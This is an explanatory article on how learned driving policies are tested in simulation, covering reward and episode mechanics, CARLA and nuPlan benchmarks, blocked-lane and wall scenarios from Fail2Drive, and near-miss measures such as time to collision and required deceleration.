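# Testing learned driving policies in simulation: blocked lanes, near misses and the effect of training resets

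## Learned driving policies and how they are tested in simulation

A learned driving policy is a function that takes in what a car observes and outputs steering and speed commands, or a planned path for a controller to follow. Engineers train the policy, usually a neural network, instead of writing its rules by hand. They do this either by fitting it to recordings of a competent driver or by letting it drive and rewarding good results. The car the policy controls is called the ego vehicle.

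Much of this work happens in simulators. Kothari, Perone and colleagues (2021) explain in *DriverGym* that testing an unproven policy on the road is too dangerous, and that putting a safety driver in every test car is slow and impractical for most research groups. Simulation removes the danger, but a policy that does well in ordinary simulated traffic can still fail when a barrier closes its lane or another car cuts in, so researchers need tests designed to find such failures.

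### One episode from start to finish

The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source machine learning software, publishes highway-env, a small simulator whose code is short enough to follow line by line. In its main task, described on the foundation's *Highway* page, the ego vehicle shares a four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles and should go fast without hitting any of them. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending event.

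An episode starts with a reset, in which the code lays out a straight road, puts the ego vehicle on it at 25 metres per second and places the other vehicles at random. The policy then receives an observation, here a table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Once a second it picks one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by one second and returns the next observation and a reward, which is a numerical score for that second of driving. In the Farama Foundation's source code, the reward has three main parts: up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30), up to 0.1 for keeping right, and −1 for a collision.

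*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) defines the terms researchers use for this loop. The state is the situation at a given moment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the policy. The policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ².

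Three seconds of highway driving make a small example. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane, where it earns nothing for keeping right. It drives at 30 metres per second (reward 0.4), slows to 25 behind another car (0.2), then hits that car and drops below 20 (−1). With γ = 0.9 the return is

0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.23.

If the car had held 25 metres per second for the third second instead of crashing, the return over the three steps would have been about 0.74. By default, the code also rescales each reward to between 0 for the worst possible second and 1 for the best. The rewards for the three seconds that end in the crash are then 0.93, 0.8 and 0, for a return of 1.65.

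A value function is a learned estimate of the future return from a given state or action. The value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. In the example, without the rescaling, the state just before the crash has a value of −1. The value one second earlier is 0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, and the value at the start is 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.23, the same figure as before. In practice, a value function averages over the many ways the traffic might develop. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

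Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to increase its expected return. Delavari and colleagues surveyed about 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator and found that more than 80% relied on "model-free" methods, which learn by trial and error without building a model of how traffic will move. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, limits how far any one update can shift the policy.

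The highway episode terminates if the ego vehicle crashes and is truncated if 40 seconds pass without a crash. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's standard interface between learning programs and simulators, reports these outcomes separately after every step, according to the foundation's *Env* page. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines a termination as reaching a terminal state that is part of the task itself, such as success or failure, and the learning rule counts no reward beyond it. A truncation comes from outside the task. The foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives the usual case as a time limit that is not included in the policy's observations; here the learning rule should still count the reward that would have followed. Older versions of the interface used one "done" signal for both, which made mistakes more likely.

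A reset is a separate operation that puts the vehicle and its surroundings into a new starting state. It normally follows either kind of ending, so one cannot tell from the reset alone which kind occurred. The difference affects how heavily the policy is penalized for a crash in training.

### Learning from a driver, and what the policy can see

Imitation learning needs no reward. Researchers record an expert, either a human or a program, and train the policy to do what the expert did in each recorded situation. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained a network called TransFuser++ (TF++) to imitate PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules.

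The method's weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the expert gets into. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a night-time run in which a pedestrian stepped into the path of TF++. The expert would have braked before the pedestrian was visible to a camera. TF++ did not, and by the time its headlights lit the pedestrian, TF++ was in a position that the expert's recordings did not contain. The researchers think this is probably why it never braked.

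A policy trained by reinforcement learning experiences the consequences of its own errors during training, but what it learns from them depends on the reward. Kothari and colleagues compared imitation with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 100 recorded street scenes. Plain imitation averaged 12.5 front, 19 side and 16 rear collisions. PPO reduced front collisions to 4.3 and side collisions to 6 but increased rear collisions to 27, which the researchers attributed to a passive ego vehicle. Imitation with deliberately disturbed training paths, a standard remedy for the gap in the recordings, had the fewest collisions in total, about 28 compared with 37 for PPO. The experiment was small, and it rewarded PPO for staying close to the human driver's recorded position, so reinforcement learning can also be a form of imitation.

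Policies also differ in what they observe. A privileged planner receives the exact position and speed of surrounding objects from the simulator. A sensor-based policy must estimate these from camera images or from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Privileged planners take little compute to run and are easy to study. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built one by imitation in *PlanT 2.0* because they could shift or delete single objects in its input and watch the planned path change, which is hard to do with images. However, privileged planners never have to detect a barrier, so their results exclude crashes caused by failing to detect one.

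### Closed-loop tests and three simulators

The easiest way to test a driving policy is to replay a recorded drive and measure how far the policy's output departs from what the driver did. In this open-loop test, the policy's output never moves the car, so an error at one moment has no effect on the next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next observation comes from nearer the kerb, and the policy has to recover.

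Of the three simulators relevant here, CARLA provides the most complete closed-loop simulation. It is open source and built on a video-game engine, and it simulates vehicle motion and camera and LiDAR readings in streets with adjustable traffic and weather. A sensor-based policy can therefore drive in it from start to finish. Its roads and traffic are artificial, and Kothari and colleagues criticised its hand-coded road users as unrealistic and lacking in variety.

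nuPlan starts instead from recordings of real driving. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced it, ruled out redrawing the camera and LiDAR data when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, so closed-loop tests in nuPlan are tests of planning and take perception for granted. The other road users can behave in two ways. In the non-reactive mode they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, and may drive straight into it. In the reactive mode, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either mode.

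The choice of traffic changes the results a good deal. nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, time to collision (how soon two vehicles would touch if both kept their course and speed), speed-limit compliance and comfort. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a replayed recording of a human drive scores 93.5 in non-reactive traffic and 80.3 in reactive traffic, presumably because the human was responding to cars that now move differently. Diffusion Planner, trained by imitation, falls from 90 to 83. CaRL, a privileged planner trained by reinforcement learning, scores 91.3 and 90.6. A newer variant, *nuPlan-R* (2025), replaces the IDM vehicles with learned ones meant to behave more like people.

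highway-env is far simpler than either. It renders no camera images and has no traffic lights, and its vehicles are boxes on lanes that follow IDM rules. The Farama Foundation lists other tasks in the package, including a junction without signals and a U-turn around blocking vehicles. Its speed makes it useful for studying a learning rule, and its results carry the least weight as evidence about a real car.

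### Driving score and success rate

CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, sends a policy along fixed routes and gives each route a driving score: the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction score that starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* compute the infraction score as

1 / (1 + Σ c × n),

where n is the number of offences of one kind and c the weight of that kind: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light.

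A policy's Leaderboard score can rise even when it crashes more. If a policy drives half of a route cleanly and then stops, the simulator ends the route after 180 seconds without action. Leaving aside the penalties for slowness and timeouts, the policy scores 50 × 1 = 50. If a retrained version finishes the route but hits one car on the way, it scores 100 × 1/1.7 = 58.8, almost nine points more. The retrained version can finish because a collision does not end a Leaderboard route, whereas the same collision would end a highway-env episode.

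The earlier formula, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by 0.6 for every vehicle collision, so on routes of about ten kilometres the penalties lowered the score faster than the added distance raised it. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that making TF++ stop early in the route raised its driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, although it cut the distance completed from 69% to 11%. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 for this reason and advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

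Success rate is a stricter measure than driving score. Bench2Drive is a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one difficult situation. Zimmerlin and colleagues define success on these routes as a driving score of 100. In one of their left-turn tests, TF++ hit an oncoming car, recovered, returned to its lane and completed the route. That run counts as a failure, although it keeps much of its driving score.

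Bench2Drive results for six policies show how much a bare score leaves out.

| Policy | How it was made | Input | Driving score | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | privileged | 81.8 | 57.3% | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | privileged | 91.9 | 85.4% | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
| PlanT 2.0 | imitation | privileged | 92.4 | 83.8% | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
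| TF++ | imitation | camera and LiDAR | 84.2 | 67.3% | Zimmerlin and colleagues |
| TFv6 | imitation | camera and LiDAR | 94.5 | 85.9% | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | privileged | 96.6 | 91.2% | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |

The figures for CaRL, PDM-Lite and TFv6, a successor of TF++, come from *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). Different teams ran these tests, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The ranking in the table doesn't follow training method or input type, and the best learned policy uses sensor input. CaRL's mean driving score was 81.8 even though it failed more than two routes in five. If the other 57.3% of its routes scored 100, the failed routes must have averaged about 57 points each.

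The test software can also inflate a policy's score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive it scored 48.6, close behind two well-known imitation-trained models, UniAD (53.4) and VAD (52.4). The benchmark's default controller had been replacing some of the models' steering with an angle towards the route. When the researchers turned off this replacement, UniAD's score fell to 19.8 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score hardly changed.

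### Why ordinary traffic rarely tests a hazard

Most driving is uneventful, so a test that samples episodes at random will be mostly uneventful too. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains a closed lane and that a policy crashes every time it meets one. A run of 100 random episodes then has about a 90% chance of containing no closed lanes. Even a very long test would give a crash rate of only 0.1%, which wouldn't show that the policy fails at every closed lane. Rare situations are also a problem in training, because the policy gets little practice with them. *AdaWM* (2025) notes that driving datasets often under-represent such corner cases.

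Simulated traffic can also keep some of the policy's mistakes from having consequences, because a vehicle that follows the IDM brakes for whatever is in front of it, including an ego vehicle that has just pulled out badly.

Waiting for hazards on real roads is slow, and staging them there puts people at risk. Gerstenecker and colleagues say the main attraction of CARLA is that researchers can set up, under controlled conditions, situations that would be dangerous or extremely rare in reality. Researchers write the hazard into the route, so the policy meets it on every run.

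## Blocked lanes and barricades as test cases

A closed lane is easy to simulate because the barrier stands still and covers a precisely known part of the road. Choosing the correct response is harder, because it depends on how much road is left and whether the object is in the way at all. The table below sorts the tests into four cases by what the policy should do. The last column shows how a driver would fare by following the crude rule of waiting for a gap and changing lane when cones appear ahead.

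| Case | Correct response | Result of the cone rule |
|---|---|---|
| One lane closed | pass when the next lane is clear | correct, if cones mark the closure |
| Whole road closed | stop and wait | a collision, since there is no open lane to move into |
| Object beside the lane | drive on | a needless lane change, if the object is a cone |
| Obstacle of unfamiliar appearance | treat it as occupied space, then pass or stop | a collision |

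A policy that follows the cone rule passes every scene in which cones close one lane, so a perfect score on those scenes doesn't show whether a policy responds to the space an object takes up or just follows the rule. The other three cases do show this. They also reveal whether a policy brakes for every object, since such a policy would do well at a closed road but wait forever behind a parked van.

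The cases can overlap, since a wall across the road closes it completely and may also be unlike anything in the training data. Odd barriers are a practical concern because real robotaxis have run into gates and chains.

### Editing a construction site

Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 to imitate PDM-Lite, then tested it by editing the list of objects the model receives. They made three changes to a standard CARLA construction site, in which a large warning sign with cones behind it closes the ego lane.

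PlanT 2.0 still steered round the construction site after it was moved out of the planner's path, whether into the opposite lane or off to the right. When the cones were removed and the sign was left standing in the lane, the planner made no attempt to avoid the sign. In effect, it had learned to steer in response to cones, whether or not they blocked its lane.

The training data made this an easy mistake. The only static objects in PlanT 2.0's training input come from construction scenes, and in CARLA's standard version of those scenes the site always blocks the car's path. The planner could therefore copy the expert well without determining where the cones stood. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect that more varied obstacles in training would reduce the problem.

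Even with the cones in place, PlanT 2.0 could plan a path that hit the obstacle. From a moderate distance, its path cleared the obstacle. Starting closer, the car needed a sharper lane change, but PlanT 2.0 still planned its usual gradual one, which went straight through the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lane in much the same way every time, so the recordings contained few sharper examples. PDM-Lite also passes very close to obstacles, which leaves little room for error, and PlanT 2.0 sometimes grazed them by returning to its lane too early.

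The researchers also tested how the policy decides whether to pass. They took four obstacle scenes in which oncoming traffic made passing unsafe and rotated the ego vehicle in small steps. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, and the data contain only successful drives, so a turned car in the recordings reliably indicated that it was safe to go. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already added training samples with the car slightly shifted and rotated, which weakened this shortcut but did not remove it.

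PlanT 2.0 showed a similar fault in a scene where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. In tests that placed the ego vehicle closer and closer to the other car, PlanT 2.0 at first planned to go more slowly, as it should. But below 6 metres it planned to drive into the other car at 36 kilometres per hour. The simulator times the parked car's move by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays that move, and the recordings contained no such late cut-in.

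These tests were open-loop, so they reveal wrong plans but not how often those plans would have ended in a crash.

### Fail2Drive: the same route with one change

The same team then ran a closed-loop test in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). They point out that the usual CARLA benchmarks reuse a small set of objects, and that researchers typically train and test models on the same scenarios. A good score may therefore reflect memorised scenes. Their benchmark adds 17 new scenario classes to CARLA, and its rules forbid training on them. Its 200 routes average 219 metres and lie on a large map with residential, industrial and rural areas.

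The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout, traffic and destination. One uses a standard CARLA scenario, or an open road with no scenario, and the other contains a single change, such as a construction site without its warning sign. If the policy does worse on the changed route, the researchers can attribute the difference to that change, because a sharp bend or heavy traffic would have affected both routes.

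The results below are success rates, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Training | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | imitation of Think2Drive | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | imitation of Think2Drive | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | not described | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
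| HiP-AD | not described | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | not described | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | imitation of PDM-Lite | camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | imitation of PDM-Lite | privileged | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D | hand-written rules | privileged | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues used the published Orion, HiP-AD and SimLingo models without describing their training. They do not present any of the seven learned models as a product of reinforcement learning. TCP and UniAD learned from recordings of Think2Drive, a reinforcement learning planner, but they copied its driving and never received a reward, so their results are evidence about imitation.

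The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85% to 58%, a relative loss of about 32%, or 27 percentage points. It had the highest success rate of the learned models on the standard routes but fell behind TF++ on the changed ones, even though TF++ has to find the obstacles with its own sensors.

PDMLite-F2D's performance barely dropped, but it had an advantage over the learned models because the researchers wrote it by extending PDM-Lite to handle the new scenarios. Its 95.3% result shows that a car can complete the changed routes, which helps in interpreting a route that every learned model fails. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise. *CaRL* reports that even the original PDM-Lite reads the type and settings of each upcoming scenario from the simulator and applies special rules to some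 of them.

To compare classes of scenario, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR).

This combined score runs from 0 to 100 and is zero if no run succeeds. The researchers concentrate on the four models that exceed 70 on the standard routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0). This is sensible because relative changes mean little for a weak model. UniAD's combined score on one group of obstacle scenes rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. The figures for single classes are also rough, since a hundred pairs over 17 classes makes about six pairs per class.

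### Roads with no way through

In the FullyBlocked class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The ego vehicle has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle, and can then finish its route. The wait is well within the 180 seconds of inaction that CARLA's Leaderboard allows.

PlanT 2.0 did worst of the four. Its combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it received the exact position of every object. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the sizes and locations of objects in its training data. TF++ had the smallest fall, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

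Comparing a construction site with and without its cones isolates the effect of the cones. The other route in each of these pairs has no obstacle, so comparing the closed road with the empty one measures the combined effect of a new arrangement of objects, perhaps a new kind of object, and the need to stop and wait. The comparison alone can't separate these effects, but there are hints that waiting is the main difficulty, at least for TF++. Trucks and vans are ordinary objects in CARLA, TF++ detected one of them, and the training recordings contained only obstacles that a car could get past.

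In the more extreme Wall class, a large wall stands across the road for 60 seconds, and on four of the five routes it carries a full-size photograph of a road. Every model's combined score fell from around 100 on the empty road to 0.0. SimLingo tried to change lane in front of one wall and hit it. At another, it adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in the picture.

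Two details make it harder to dismiss the result as a camera-based policy being fooled by a contrived test, a life-size photograph of a road. TF++ also has LiDAR, whose readings don't depend on what is printed on the wall, yet it neither detected the wall nor reacted to it. The models also failed on the fifth route, which has a plain brick wall, since a combined score of zero means that no run succeeded.

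These two classes belong to a group of scenarios that require behaviour rarely or never shown in training. The four strongest models lost an average of 53.6% of their combined score on this group, more than on any other. In another class in the group, pedestrians walk ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane, and the car must follow slowly or overtake carefully. SimLingo collided in 87% of these runs. It also generates text descriptions of its driving, which often mentioned slowing down for a car or a cyclist that did not exist.

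### Unfamiliar obstacles and harmless ones

The CustomObstacles class closes a lane with large objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles. They are clearly visible to cameras and LiDAR. Combined scores dropped to between 11 and 12 for HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, and to 22.8 for TF++. Many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's own, so Gerstenecker and colleagues doubt that surface texture explains the failures. They think the models respond to familiar arrangements, such as cones with a warning sign, and lack a general response to objects in the lane.

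Changes to the construction site support that reading and confirm in closed-loop driving what the edited scenes had suggested about PlanT 2.0. When the cones were removed but the large sign stayed in the lane, its combined score dropped from 100 to 0. TF++ depended on the sign instead, and its score dropped from 33 to 0 without it. Both scores are needed to see that TF++ was already failing most of these construction sites with the sign in place. SimLingo's score fell less, from 76 to 56.

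When the researchers changed only the angle of a parked car, TF++ and HiP-AD often still detected it at CARLA's usual parking angle. TF++ sometimes avoided the car despite this error.

The models did much better with objects that required no reaction, such as roadworks beyond the edge of the road, a crowd on the pavement, or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The average loss here for the four strongest models was only about 4%. PlanT 2.0 was again the most easily misled. It swerved to avoid a construction site that was not in its path, and also a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand in a standard construction scene. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lane for roadworks beside the road, but usually carried on.

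The losses also averaged only 7.2% in scenes where the car just had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. In one class of these scenes, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. TF++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs and stand upright, than to pigs and crocodiles.

This is some evidence against the broadest conclusion in *Fail2Drive*, that none of the models learned a general representation of obstacles. The models often brake for an unfamiliar obstacle that moves into their path, but they are much worse at steering round or waiting behind one that is stationary in the lane.

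### Perception, planning and fallback

A collision with a barrier can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

In a perception failure, the policy does not detect the obstacle or gets its shape or position wrong. For example, TF++ failed to detect an obstacle in the CustomObstacles class. The network drew no box around it even though the LiDAR data contained it, so better sensors would not have helped.

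In a planning failure, the policy has the obstacle's position and still chooses a bad path or speed. Whenever PlanT 2.0 fails to avoid an object in its input, that is a planning failure, because the simulator supplies the object's position. Better detection could not, then, fix its response to a construction site without cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, more varied expert driving and larger safety margins in the demonstrations.

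Fallback behaviour is what a policy does when none of its practised manoeuvres fits. At a closed road, the policy should stop, but the models in Fail2Drive tended to continue along the lane. This needs separate treatment from other planning failures because practice at passing obstacles does not teach a car to wait behind one. PlanT 2.0 behaved similarly after a collision. The recordings it was trained on contained no crashes, so it often accelerated again and hit something else. In CARLA this can even help, since a car that pushes its way out of the wreckage may finish the route.

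Sorting failures in this way requires some information about what the policy detected. TF++ and HiP-AD help because they output boxes around the objects they find. For a policy that outputs only steering and speed, a crash into a truck looks the same whether the network missed the truck or had no suitable response to it. Comparing a privileged planner with a sensor-based one gives a rough idea of how much perception matters, but the two usually differ in other ways too. In *Think2Drive*, Li, Jia and colleagues trained TCP to imitate their privileged planner using a single camera's view and other sensor data. TCP hit fixed objects 6.75 times per kilometre, compared with 0.29 for the planner. They attribute the gap to both the difficulty of perception and the losses from imitation, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

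### How policies trained by reinforcement learning handle obstacles

The most detailed obstacle results for a policy trained by reinforcement learning come from Think2Drive. Li and colleagues first train a world model, a network that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. The planner then trains mostly on these predictions, which is much faster than training in CARLA. Like PlanT 2.0, the planner is privileged. The supplement describes its input as a 128 by 128 grid of the road seen from above, with a separate layer for obstacles.

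The figures below give the share of runs in which Think2Drive completed the route without any offence. In each scenario, the ego vehicle has to get past something at least partly in its lane. Traffic in the neighbouring lane moves either in the same direction or towards the ego vehicle.

| Obstacle | Next lane in same direction | Next lane oncoming |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | 90% | 91% |
| Construction site | 84% | 72% |
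| Crashed cars | 81% | 61% |
| Slow-moving hazard | 75% | 92% |

The scenario with crashed cars and oncoming traffic had the worst result of all 39. The wreck takes up a longer stretch of road than a parked car or a construction site, so the ego vehicle spends longer on the wrong side. Li and colleagues found that it typically failed at the end of the manoeuvre, hitting an oncoming car while returning to its own lane. CARLA randomises the oncoming traffic, typically with speeds of 8 to 18 metres per second and spacings of 15 to 50 metres. At the fastest speed and tightest spacing, a gap lasts about 0.8 seconds. The ego vehicle starts from a standstill, so some of these runs may offer few usable gaps, and a patient driver would have to let the short ones pass.

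Many of PlanT 2.0's Bench2Drive failures also occurred in scenes like these, including construction sites with oncoming traffic. Passing a closed lane is evidently hard for a planner trained either way, but PlanT 2.0 tended to scrape the obstacle, while Think2Drive tended to misjudge the traffic.

Most of these results belong to the first of the four cases, in which one lane is closed but there is a way past. Think2Drive's closest scenario to a closed road is one where it meets a stopped vehicle while turning at a junction and must brake or avoid it. It succeeded in 80% of those runs. The 390 evaluation routes were different from the 1,600 training routes but contained the same types of scenario. Li and colleagues did not test the policy with the cones moved, the sign removed or a wall put up.

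Most of the findings about imitation therefore remain untested on Think2Drive, which may well do better in some of these tests. In training, a reinforcement learning policy loses reward when it crashes after stopping too close to an obstacle or turning out in front of oncoming traffic. This ought to weaken the shortcuts that PlanT 2.0 based on its own distance and angle. There is less reason to expect an advantage with unfamiliar obstacles. If every construction site in training has cones and every obstacle leaves a way past, a policy that follows the cone rule earns as much reward as one that understands occupied space. The obstacle layer in Think2Drive's input may help, since a hay bale and a cone would differ there only in size and shape, but PlanT 2.0 also had exact positions and still failed with unfamiliar obstacles.

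It is also unclear how well the Think2Drive results carry over to other tests. *CaRL* reports that a version of Think2Drive rebuilt from the published description achieved a driving score of only 7 on a set of routes where CaRL scored 64. The rebuilt version may lack details that matter, and the routes differ from those that Li and colleagues used. The original model is not public, so other teams can't easily settle the question or test the model on Fail2Drive.

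*Raw2Drive* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that drives from raw sensor data. Training starts with a privileged world model and planner, which then guide the sensor-based version. On Bench2Drive, Raw2Drive had a driving score of 71.4 and a success rate of 50.2%, compared with a success rate of 67.3% for TF++. These scores combine results from merging, junctions, emergency braking and obstacles, so they don't show how Raw2Drive handles a closed lane or a closed road.

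CaRL, whose reward is based mainly on how much of the route it completes, trained on only seven types of scenario. Its main CARLA test uses routes carried over from the older Leaderboard, which lack newer scenarios such as construction sites. The failures described in the paper are missed motorway exits and rear-end collisions by other cars.

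## Near misses: definitions, measures and test scenarios

Most blocked-lane tests end with the ego vehicle getting past the obstacle, waiting or hitting something. Moving traffic adds encounters in which the vehicle narrowly avoids a collision. Researchers call these near misses, near crashes or near accidents, but use these terms for three different things.

"Near miss" can refer to an outcome, a starting state or a whole scenario. In the outcome, two road users come very close but do not touch. The starting state is a second or two before a likely collision, and a test or training episode begins from it. The scenario is scripted to make such a state or outcome likely, for example by sending a car out from behind a building. A careful policy can slow down early and get through that scenario without a close encounter, so a high success rate "in near-accident scenarios" does not show how much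 room the policy left.

### Measuring how close it was

Counting near-miss outcomes requires a measure of closeness and a threshold. The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), which the traffic researcher Hayward introduced in 1972. For an ego vehicle approaching something in its own lane, it is

TTC = d / (v_ego − v_other),

where d is the gap and v_ego and v_other are the two speeds. It exists only while the ego vehicle is the faster of the two. Testers commonly report the lowest value during the encounter.

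Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is

PET = t_arrival − t_departure,

the time between the first road user leaving the shared spot and the second one reaching it. If a pedestrian steps clear of the car's path and the car gets there 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), a track experiment, PET was available only when the person crossed ahead of the vehicle, and TTC only when the two were on a collision course.

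Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the other party kept its speed:

a = (v_ego − v_other)² / (2d).

*HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, describes it as a more direct measure of how much evasive action an encounter requires.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), 30 metres from a stopped car. Its time to collision (TTC) is 30/15 = 2 seconds, and it must brake at 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s² to avoid hitting the car. If it waits half a second, it covers another 7.5 metres and then has to brake at 15²/(2 × 22.5) = 5 m/s².

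| Delay before braking | Distance left | TTC | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 m | 2.0 s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | 1.0 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 s | 15 m/s² |

TTC falls at a steady rate, but the required braking rises increasingly fast. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 m/s², so after a little more than one second, braking alone can no longer prevent the crash. An episode that starts in the last row can show how hard the car hits or whether it swerves, but not whether it brakes in time.

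The same problem affects training. *DRARL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a policy on disengagements, when an automated car stops driving itself and a person or another system takes over. The mistake usually came before the disengagement, so training had to start from an earlier point too.

For a stopped obstacle, the two formulas combine into a = v/(2 × TTC). With a TTC of 2 seconds, a car at walking pace (1.5 metres per second) needs to brake at less than 0.4 m/s², while a car at 30 metres per second needs 7.5 m/s², which is close to the most its brakes can deliver. Both encounters fall in the same category under a TTC threshold that ignores speed.

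TTC also assumes that nobody turns, brakes or accelerates. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed measures of this kind and found TTC well suited to one car following another. At junctions, TTC is often infinite if the calculation treats each vehicle as a single point, because two points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant, even when their paths cross. Giving the vehicles a realistic size helps somewhat. For urban junctions, Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

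### Four hard cases

A car that passes a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second with 30 centimetres to spare is not on a collision course, so there is no TTC and no braking requirement. Their paths don't cross, so there is no PET either. A distance threshold of half a metre would flag the pass, but it would also flag a car passing at 15 metres per second, which has 100 times the kinetic energy. Some measures include the severity of the possible collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists Chan's Crash Index Function, which builds on TTC, as one of them. Recording both distance and speed is a simpler way to tell the two passes apart.

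Sometimes the other driver causes the near miss. When a car cuts in sharply, the ego vehicle's TTC drops at once, whatever the policy was doing. These encounters still belong in the score because the policy's response can decide how they end. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) tested a camera-based policy trained by imitation on 1,000 variants of a cut-in in CARLA, which differed in distance, speed and angle. The policy crashed in 565 of them. The researchers then added a second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that could override the policy with emergency actions such as braking, and crashes fell to 128. At least 437 of the original crashes were therefore avoidable, although the other driver started every conflict. The second controller was trained on one variant from the same family, so the experiment shows little about other hazards.

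Formal rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets safe distances on the assumption that everyone takes due care, can be used to assign blame. A test can record who was at fault under such a rule and score the policy's response separately.

A policy that never moves causes no near misses, so its rate per hour is zero and its rate per kilometre is undefined. Tests therefore have to measure progress as well, and *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a clear way to do this. It evaluated a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 500 random scenarios and reported three results separately: the share of scenarios with a collision, the share in which dense traffic stopped the ego vehicle from getting past the conflict point, and the average minimum distance to other vehicles. A policy that never moved would have few collisions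 but would fail to pass the conflict point in every scenario.

The last case is a policy that avoids the car ahead by braking so hard that the car behind hits it. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a stopped car and travelling at 15 metres per second. This case adds a follower 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, travelling at the same speed, whose driver takes one second to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3.75 m/s², it uses all 30 metres, and the follower can stop in time by braking at 4.5 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 14 metres, and the follower would need to brake at more than 12 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake.

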